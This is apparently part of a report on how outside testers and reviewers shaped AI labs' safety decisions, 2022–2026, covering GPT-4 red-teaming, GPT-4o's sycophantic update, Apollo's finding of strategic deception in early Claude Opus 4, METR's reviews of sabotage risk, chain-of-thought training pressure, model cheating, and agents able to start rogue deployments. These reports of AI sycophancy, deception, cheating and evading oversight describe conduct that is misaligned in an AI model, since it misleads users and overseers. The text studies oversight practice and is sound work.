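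Common Sense Media, a child safety group that was not on OpenAI's council, tested the teen version. In October, when teenagers had been using the product for seven weeks, the group called it an unacceptable risk and said it had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

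## Outside testers before a model's release, 2022 to 2025

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for teenagers after OpenAI launched it. Labs also let some outsiders test a model before release, when it is easier to fix or hold back. Advisers mostly offer judgements, but a tester can give the lab a fact it lacked, such as a request that gets the model to do something dangerous. In the experiments on group decisions, groups did better when they discussed facts that not everyone knew, so testers ought to be especially useful. But a lab may already know the fact, doubt it or ignore it.

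### What GPT-4's testers changed

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts looked for its faults. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law, healthcare and AI alignment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is a lab's account of a new model's risks and how the lab tested for them. One of the experts, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI's red team* (2023).

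OpenAI admitted that its choice of testers was biased. Most of the testers had advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the company thought it had probably favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Testers like these may overlook the same risks as the lab, though less so in a field like chemistry, where a professor knows much that most AI researchers don't.

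Chemistry also provides the clearest example of a change. An early version of GPT-4 gave an expert instructions for making a dangerous chemical, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI then collected more training data on such requests, and the released version refused the same request. The company also trained the model on prompts its testers had written, and used their findings to decide which automated tests to build. These were decisions, the highest of the four levels of effect, though they concerned how to train the model, not whether to release it. The account is OpenAI's own, but it is specific enough to be credible. GPT-4 was also 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests, but that figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety training, so it doesn't measure the testers' effect.

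The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's nonprofit, tested for a more speculative danger, that GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, found that the versions it tried could not. But ARC couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had access to the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could judge the danger reliably. It released GPT-4 without waiting for those tests. ARC's work changed the published argument, but there is no sign that it affected the release.

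OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might speed up competition between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because it worried about a race, and it regarded this kind of forecasting as experimental. It did not wait another six months. The forecasters had predicted the effect of a delay, not necessarily recommended one, but their prediction apparently did not change the launch date.

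### A tester goes to the board

Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark used AI to make video adverts, got early access to GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022 and then asked to join the safety testing. He described what followed in a November 2023 essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and on the 80,000 Hours podcast. This is his own account, and it covers only the first two months of testing.

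Labenz recalled about 30 testers, of whom perhaps half were active. Most had little skill at prompting language models. One reported that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3, and Labenz was certain this tester had used it badly. Such a tester can do harm, because the lab may mistake a poor test for evidence that the model is weak.

The first version that Labenz tried would help with any request, however harmful. OpenAI later gave him a version that it expected to refuse dangerous requests, but he found that it refused only the most obvious ones. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff said they couldn't reproduce the problem, so he sent them screenshots.

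Labenz still told OpenAI he supported releasing GPT-4, because he thought it was too weak to cause a catastrophe. He was more worried about its successor. He asked whether the company had set conditions for a release and whether it had a plan for controlling stronger models, and staff replied they couldn't discuss it. He said he would have to tell someone more senior. Friends in AI safety advised him to approach OpenAI's board.

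The board member Labenz met had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. He urged her to try it and to find out whether the company's controls were keeping up with its models. Meanwhile, another tester told OpenAI that Labenz was talking to people about his concerns, and OpenAI removed Labenz from the programme. The board member asked the company about him, then wrote to him that she had heard of his "indiscretions" and would pursue the matter internally. Labenz says he has recalled the meeting so often that his memory of it may have changed.

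OpenAI had reason to be annoyed because Labenz had described an unreleased product to his friends. But it lost a tester who had at times written half the messages in the testers' channel, and it gave the other testers a reason to keep quiet. If his account is right, OpenAI's staff also behaved a little like the "mindguards" in Janis's model, because they discredited him when a board member looked into his warning.

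Labenz was partly wrong, too. He knew a lot about the model but almost nothing about OpenAI's plans. Weeks later the company launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, and much better safeguards than any he had tested. He wrote to OpenAI that he was reassured, and a year later he gave it considerable credit for its work on safety. He had also warned the company that telling testers so little might radicalise some of them, and he says it agreed to do some things differently.

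One of Labenz's reports had no effect for about a year. He had found a prompt that made GPT-4 try to trick someone into revealing personal information, even though the prompt made the crime obvious. OpenAI says it learned from its testers' prompts, but Labenz ran this one on each new version of GPT-4, found that it still worked, and reported it again. A version released in November 2023 refused it but still complied with a subtler request. Labenz thought OpenAI could have fixed the problem easily but had not made it a priority.

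In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid", and Altman returned within days. It is unknown whether Labenz's warning affected the board, and it would be a stretch to credit him with the dismissal. Labenz guessed that his story had at most "planted a seed". Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that nearly everyone involved denied that the dispute was about a specific disagreement over safety.

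### The GPT-4o update that felt wrong

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

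Some of OpenAI's own expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) calls them "internal experts" and describes them as experienced model designers who knew the company's rules for model behaviour well. OpenAI used outside testers for its most advanced models and for risky new products, but it mentioned none in its account of this update.

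The testers had doubts about the new version, but automated tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the problem for some time. The testers had not named sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the version based on the test and trial results, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

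The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please people will do well in such a trial even if it is bad for them. The testers' unease was vague, but they were less likely to make the same errors as the training method, so OpenAI should have given their unease more weight.

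OpenAI said it would treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence against the model was people's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let outside volunteers try a model early. It followed through on at least part of this when it published its first sycophancy results with GPT-5 that August. The promise to block launches is harder to check because the public seldom hears about blocked launches.

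The testers' warning had no effect on the launch. OpenAI decided to withdraw the model after two days of watching how people used it, and users' complaints were part of the evidence. The outsiders who influenced OpenAI were therefore its customers, and only after the release. This account comes entirely from OpenAI, but a company has little reason to invent a story in which it overrules its own experts and turns out to be wrong.

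### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

A few weeks later Anthropic published an outside group's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, to look for problems that its own staff might have missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reproduces Apollo's summary. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo did not think the model was capable of causing a catastrophe, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either to the public or inside the company.

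Anthropic replied that it had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most of the problem to a fault in the early version, which was far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. It also noted that Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal at any cost in most of its scenarios, and that some scenarios were visibly artificial. But it accepted that the increase over its previous model was "highly concerning". Its reply did not address the advice about internal use.

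Anthropic's engineers then changed the training in several ways. They had accidentally left out a set of training examples that dealt with harmful instructions, and they put it back, though they didn't think the omission was the only cause. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released a later version of Opus 4.

Anthropic said it had no results from Apollo's tests for the version it released. For its final check, it relied on its own audits, in which an AI system put the model through many simulated situations, some similar to Apollo's. Based on these audits, it believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

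A second round with Apollo could have been worth a good deal. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the repairs had failed, and that Anthropic's audit would detect a failure 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the repairs had failed is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8} \approx 7\%.$$

If Apollo then ran an equally good test, with errors independent of Anthropic's, and also found nothing, the chance would fall to about 2%. The chance would stay at 7% if Apollo's test would miss exactly the same failures as Anthropic's. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic did say it hired Apollo to cover gaps in its own tests.

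Apollo clearly changed the published argument, because Anthropic had to print its advice and answer it. Anthropic also decided to repair the model, but it isn't clear that Apollo caused this. Anthropic says it had found the fault independently, and a lab would presumably fix a model that helped with plans for terrorism in tests anyway. Anthropic is the source for both the advice and the response, and the public might never have heard of either if it hadn't disclosed them. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism for late or missing safety reports.

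Other outside testers may have had more influence on how Anthropic released Opus 4. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safeguards to what a model can do, Anthropic had to decide whether the model needed stricter protections, mainly against its use for biological weapons. Several outside testers said that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections, so it applied them as a precaution. Anthropic's own tests pointed in the same direction, so the testers were one cause among several. The company is again the source for this account.

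### Two rivals test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and published the results together in August. Competitors are promising testers because they understand the technology and have a strong incentive to look for faults. But both labs tested only models that were already public, so the exchange could not affect their release.

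OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Each lab relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models so that the tests could run without interference. OpenAI (2025) warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. For instance, some of its test conversations were written to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, which gave Claude an advantage.

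| Subject of the tests | Main result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions over a user's | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than OpenAI's other models | OpenAI |
| Resisting attempts to get round safety training | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI |
| Making up facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and invented more | OpenAI |
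| Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did it least | OpenAI |
| Helping people misuse the model | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 | Anthropic |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned and considered o3 the most robust of OpenAI's. But Anthropic was cautious about its own methods and described the science of such tests as "far from mature".

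OpenAI did not credit the exchange with any specific change to a model. It said that Anthropic's findings about o3 matched its own and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic had found. It said GPT-5, launched earlier in August, was better in several of these areas, but it attributed the improvement to its own training methods. It welcomed some unfamiliar scenarios, such as tests of how a model behaves when it discovers wrongdoing, as extra confirmation that its models behaved well outside its usual tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic presented the exercise as a way to develop the field and establish good practice. Anthropic doesn't seem to have credited the exchange with a change to Claude either.

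The effect was therefore on the published argument. Each lab reported for itself what it found in the other's models and what it learned about its own. OpenAI may have understated what it learned, since a company would rather announce that a rival confirmed its priorities than that a rival corrected them. It is also plausible that the two labs were already looking for the same faults.

Neither lab examined the other's overall case that its models were safe enough to use. That October, Anthropic published an outside review of its own case, by METR, alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025).

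## METR's first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026

METR checked Anthropic's argument about how dangerous its models were, whereas Apollo and OpenAI had tested the models. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk". This is the risk that a model will, on its own, take harmful actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did not yet require such a report, but Bowman and colleagues wanted to practise before a more capable model made one compulsory.

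By May 2026 METR had reviewed this report and two later documents. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time, but became more critical of the evidence for it.

### How a review works

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft of the report on 20 August 2025. The two sides discussed it in a joint chat channel, and Anthropic answered METR's questions in writing and on calls. Both sides revised their documents several times and published them on 28 October. METR also saw a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and had permission to ask Apollo what it had found in the early version of Opus 4.

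METR could read the passages that Anthropic planned to hide from the public, so it could say whether they mattered. The passages covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data, and METR thought it reasonable to hide them. But METR asked Anthropic to summarise the hidden evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models, and Anthropic added some detail. METR could not directly verify one part of that evidence, an estimate of how much more computation had gone into the new model.

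METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue makes a supporting claim meaningfully less certain but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue would probably overturn it, and METR raised none in these reviews. The table compares the October review with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

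| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger under review | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research |
| Main access beyond the public text | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to a checklist, one employee interview | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, details of a staff survey, some results of internal monitoring of AI progress |
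| Issues before revisions | 6 significant, 17 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor | 5 significant, 4 minor |
| Issues after revisions | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |
| METR's verdict | Agreed, and found the evidence strong enough | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |

These counts are a rough guide to METR's influence. Some of the 12 issues left in October were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone. An issue can disappear because the lab did more work, deleted a sentence, or told METR something in private. The list for May is short because METR reviewed only one section of a longer report.

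### A question about the model's written reasoning

Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, helps people look for signs of bad intentions, but training can make it misleading. If developers penalise a model for writing that it plans to cheat, it may learn either not to cheat or to cheat without writing about it.

METR wanted to know how far it could trust the model's written reasoning. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had never directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception or other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It withdrew its answer and revised parts of the report.

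In the published version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It said there had been "internal miscommunications" about this, which "became clear only in response to questions from METR". It had moved away from the practice in the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and said working with METR had helped speed up some of the changes.

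This is unusually good evidence that an outsider caused a change. METR asked about a specific point, no public incident had drawn attention to it, and Anthropic's acknowledgement was embarrassing, unlike a routine thank-you to a reviewer. The question led Anthropic to change its published argument and probably to make a decision about training sooner. But the phrase "speed up" suggests that Anthropic would have made some of these changes anyway, and it still concluded that the risk was very low.

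METR's question made Anthropic look for the training pressure, although METR did not discover it itself. Somebody at Anthropic presumably knew how the models had been trained, but the people answering the checklist did not, or had misunderstood. Similarly, groups in the experiments on group decisions often failed because a fact known to one member never came up.

Other mistakes of this kind may have gone unnoticed, because METR had little chance to check Anthropic's answers with Anthropic employees. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the company's answers. If one in five knowledgeable employees knew of an error, one interview would have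 a 20% chance of reaching such an employee, and ten interviews would have about an 89% chance of reaching at least one ($1 - 0.8^{10}$).

Anthropic's correction also did not stop the problem from recurring. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up the first case, then describes two later technical errors. In both, the system that scores a model during training had access to the model's private reasoning. One error affected a tiny share of Opus 4.6's training. The other affected about 8% of training episodes for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, where it went unnoticed for a long time.

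A reader of the post doubted that the larger error had done any harm, because it affected only tasks such as office work, where the scoring should depend only on whether the model finished the job. Someone argued in another reply that the scoring system might well have penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat. The post estimates that one person could have produced a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. METR had got Anthropic to correct its account of past training, but Anthropic still had no process that would reliably catch another accident.

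### The review of Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and shared its sabotage report with METR a few days later, so the review could not affect the launch. METR sent a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. On 12 March METR published reviews of both versions and told readers to rely on the review of the original (METR, 2026). That was sensible, because if METR had reviewed only the revised report, the public would not have seen how many problems Anthropic had missed on its own.

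The revisions resolved two significant and six minor issues. On one of the significant issues, Anthropic had argued mainly that its reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful actions, was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and METR replied that other stages of training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough what abilities a model would need for sabotage. After the revisions, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.

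The main disagreements remained. Anthropic relied heavily on simulated scenarios that might reveal a model's bad intentions. METR expected models to recognise that many of these scenarios were artificial, which would make good behaviour in them weak evidence of good intentions. It wanted Anthropic to find out how often the model recognised this and whether doing so changed its behaviour. METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

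METR had its own evidence from measuring how long a task each model could complete. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating 19 times and the previous model, Opus 4.5, five times. The comparison was loose because METR had used different procedures to look for cheating in the two models. But it gave METR a reason to doubt that Anthropic's tests had found every kind of bad behaviour, and that Opus 4.6 was as well behaved as Opus 4.5.

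Anthropic's private answers settled some other points and raised one new doubt. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that people had then done a basic check of those. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained mistakes.

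METR was still "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests, but it agreed that the overall risk was very low. It agreed partly because people had by then been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR said it would have been less confident without that evidence, which Anthropic could not have had when it decided to release the model.

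### The power to stop a review

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's Opus 4.6 review, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic could also veto the review's publication.

Anthropic made little use of either power. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and said that none of its major conclusions relied on the missing information. In May 2026 Anthropic had the same powers and removed nothing. In October 2025 it had reviewed METR's text before publication and asked for no changes, with the informal understanding that it was checking for leaks rather than approving conclusions.

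The 2026 agreements let METR say publicly, at any time, that it was reviewing a report. People would therefore have noticed if Anthropic had blocked a review, which made the veto less dangerous than a secret one. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften the wording without being asked, and readers could not detect that. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Later in 2026, it got stronger terms from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

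### Sixteen employees and a threshold

METR's most revealing dispute with Anthropic was about a staff survey. Anthropic's RSP required it to judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Earlier models had failed Anthropic's automated tests clearly enough to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached the limits set for those tests. In the model's system card, Anthropic said it now relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

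The key question was whether modest improvements to the software and tools around the model could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of the 16 employees said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

In March, METR objected that this overstated the result. Anthropic had followed up with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, which might have put pressure on them to change their minds. METR did not know enough about the conversations to say how much.

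Anthropic said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. That is plausible, because the threshold is high. A model can do most of an entry-level researcher's short tasks and still be unable to manage a project for months. Anthropic had also promised to write a sabotage report whether or not Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, so it had less reason to push for a no.

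For the May review, Anthropic gave METR summaries of the five conversations. METR, which saw only these summaries, found no reason to think the conversations had involved strong pressure. It also learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and said this person "was clearly answering something different". In the end, 15 employees had said the model was unlikely to meet the threshold, and one had not said either way.

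Following up with only one side can distort a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose five of 20 people surveyed think the threshold has been met, and everyone has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, one of the five will wrongly say no, and three of the other 15 will wrongly say yes. If the company follows up only on the yes answers, it will correct the three mistaken ones but miss the mistaken no, and so count four believers instead of five. Following up with everyone would have avoided this.

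The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest one covered any chance below 50% that the model met the threshold. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it did. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

The wording may also have nudged people towards answering no. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. In the experiments on groupthink, leaders who named their preferred solution early heard fewer alternatives. A heading on a form is a much weaker signal than a leader's opinion, but staff could still see from it which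 answer the company expected.

The survey was not anonymous, since Anthropic knew whom to message, so it is weak evidence of what staff privately believed. It does show that people at the company disagreed at first, or understood the question differently, while the public summary gave the impression that they were unanimous. The system card did mention that some respondents thought the model could already do the job with good enough tools.

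### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

The May review covered the broader danger of AI automating research and development, which could help people invent weapons or speed up AI progress until nobody could control it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main evidence was the staff survey.

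METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

Apart from the survey's design, METR had three main objections:

- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields. It assumed that if a model could not automate AI research, it could not automate dangerous research in biology or cybersecurity either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.
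- Anthropic's staff might be bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR had run randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, and that experience made it sceptical of surveys like this one.
- Full automation is not necessary for danger. If AI ran every experiment while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR expected Anthropic to respond to the review by explaining that one employee had never directly answered the survey question, and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements that the survey had asked about. Because of these expected changes, METR removed one significant and one minor issue from its updated review. The changes would make Anthropic's report more accurate but would not answer any of the three objections above.

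METR almost certainly prompted the correction about the missing answer, since the fact came up in private correspondence. Other critics had complained about the survey more generally. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reacted with "Yikes" to Anthropic's reliance on it. Even with access to the survey's questions and follow-ups, METR changed only the published argument, the second of the four levels of effect. Anthropic's stated estimate of the risk remained "very low", and METR did not ask for a higher one.

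Only the first of the three reviews seems to have affected a decision, which was about training pressure. Bowman and colleagues also said that writing the pilot report and working with the reviewers led them to revise their account of how sabotage might happen. They credited both METR and the internal Stress-Testing team, so some of that change might have happened without an outsider. They did not accept every criticism, and published with some disagreements unresolved rather than wait.

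### METR builds its own case

In all three reviews, METR responded to an argument that Anthropic had written. Anthropic chose the question, the categories of danger and most of the evidence. A reviewer can point out gaps in such an argument but may not think of a danger that the lab has left out.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that METR would start periodically assessing whole companies rather than single models, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. It first did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participating. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what confidential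 material could be published, and then wrote the public report.

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It examined the evidence for means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could robustly withstand the companies' efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

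This sounds more alarming than "very low but not negligible", a phrase METR had agreed with in March, but both conclusions can be true. Anthropic had asked how likely its model was to contribute to a catastrophe, while METR asked what agents could plausibly do. A small rogue deployment that staff quickly found and shut down would count towards METR's answer but cause no catastrophe. The Gates and Rumsfeld panels on missiles had differed in much the same way. By choosing its own question, METR drew attention to a danger that readers of Anthropic's report could easily have overlooked.

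| | Reviews of Anthropic's reports | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the main argument | Anthropic | METR |
| What METR assessed | Anthropic's case about particular models | AI use inside four companies |
| Could a company block publication? | Yes, in the two 2026 reviews | No |
| Could a company hide confidential facts? | Yes | Yes |
| Could a company leave unnoticed? | No, in 2026 METR could say it was reviewing | Yes, until it approved the use of its confidential information |

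METR gained independence in one way but lost some because companies could limit what it disclosed. A company could withdraw from the project silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential facts, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the facts were highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledged that it had accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies, which made it less willing to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stood by its conclusions. A reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right while participation is voluntary, although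 a company that withdrew would also lose credible outside evidence in its favour.

### Why METR agreed every time

The simplest explanation for METR's agreement is that Anthropic was right. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, which would seriously limit its ability to carry out sabotage. METR had measured these models' abilities itself, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of their limits. METR also publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing with the company, which a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would have been less likely to do.

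What happened later is weaker support than it seems. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was either 0.1% or 5%. The absence of a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by only

$$\frac{0.999}{0.95} \approx 1.05.$$

METR's evidence from public use was somewhat better than this, because METR also looked for less serious incidents and surprising new abilities, which should show up more often than catastrophes.

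Shared assumptions may also have contributed to the agreement between METR and Anthropic. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's nonprofit, and its staff worry about many of the same dangers as Anthropic's safety teams. Both relied heavily on the idea that sabotage is too complicated for these models. In October METR complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. If both underestimated how easily a model could do these things, they would still have agreed, and their agreement would have looked just as reassuring.

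The reviews were also a fairly weak test because "very low" is vague. It could mean one in a million to one reader and one in a hundred to another. Anthropic said its staff did not understand the dangers well enough to agree on a precise probability, and METR did not give one either. So nobody can calculate a weight of advice for these reviews, or tell whether a criticism moved Anthropic's private estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Both would have been possible if Anthropic had written down even a rough range before METR replied.

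Anthropic was probably right about these models, and METR's agreement makes that somewhat more likely. But if a risk is very low, a careful reviewer and a compliant one will both say so, so these three verdicts provide little evidence of what METR would do if a lab's conclusion were wrong. The May review is the best evidence, because METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, and Anthropic let it publish that. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report were a harder test, because by then the models were much more capable.

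## METR and Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, August to November 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. METR then spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that progress had roughly doubled. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress. Anthropic had already come close to METR's conclusion in the private version of its August report, so METR may have had less influence on the November statement than it appears.

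### What the threshold measures

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the threshold in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that took effect in July. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. The threshold has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
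- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The word "expects" matters, because it means the company can meet the threshold before progress has actually doubled.

METR may have helped shape Anthropic's updated threshold for automated AI research. In May, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all the research itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the updated threshold. The timing is consistent with METR's influence, but many people in the field had the same worry, so Anthropic could have made the change without METR.

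### What Anthropic said in public and in private

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covered models up to 15 July. The company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

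METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers from this version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 based on one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

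METR was right about the wording. If the best estimate is 1.97 and errors of about 0.3 in either direction are typical, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance somewhat. But by saying "not yet", it still gave readers a fairly confident no when it privately thought the answer could be yes.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's best tests of research tasks were no longer useful because the models scored too well on them.

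### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" in February to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that most of the coverage led with this change.

Anthropic had not found proof of greater danger, and thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The change seems to reflect growing uncertainty about more capable models. Anthropic listed several limitations, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, might recognise tests more often than it realised, and might change suddenly in ability as they grew larger.

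METR had pressed the first two points in its March review of Opus 4.6, so it may have contributed to the higher rating. But by summer the labs' own staff were talking openly about models that noticed when they were being tested, and Anthropic had to assess a new model, Mythos 5, and an unreleased one it called Model 2.

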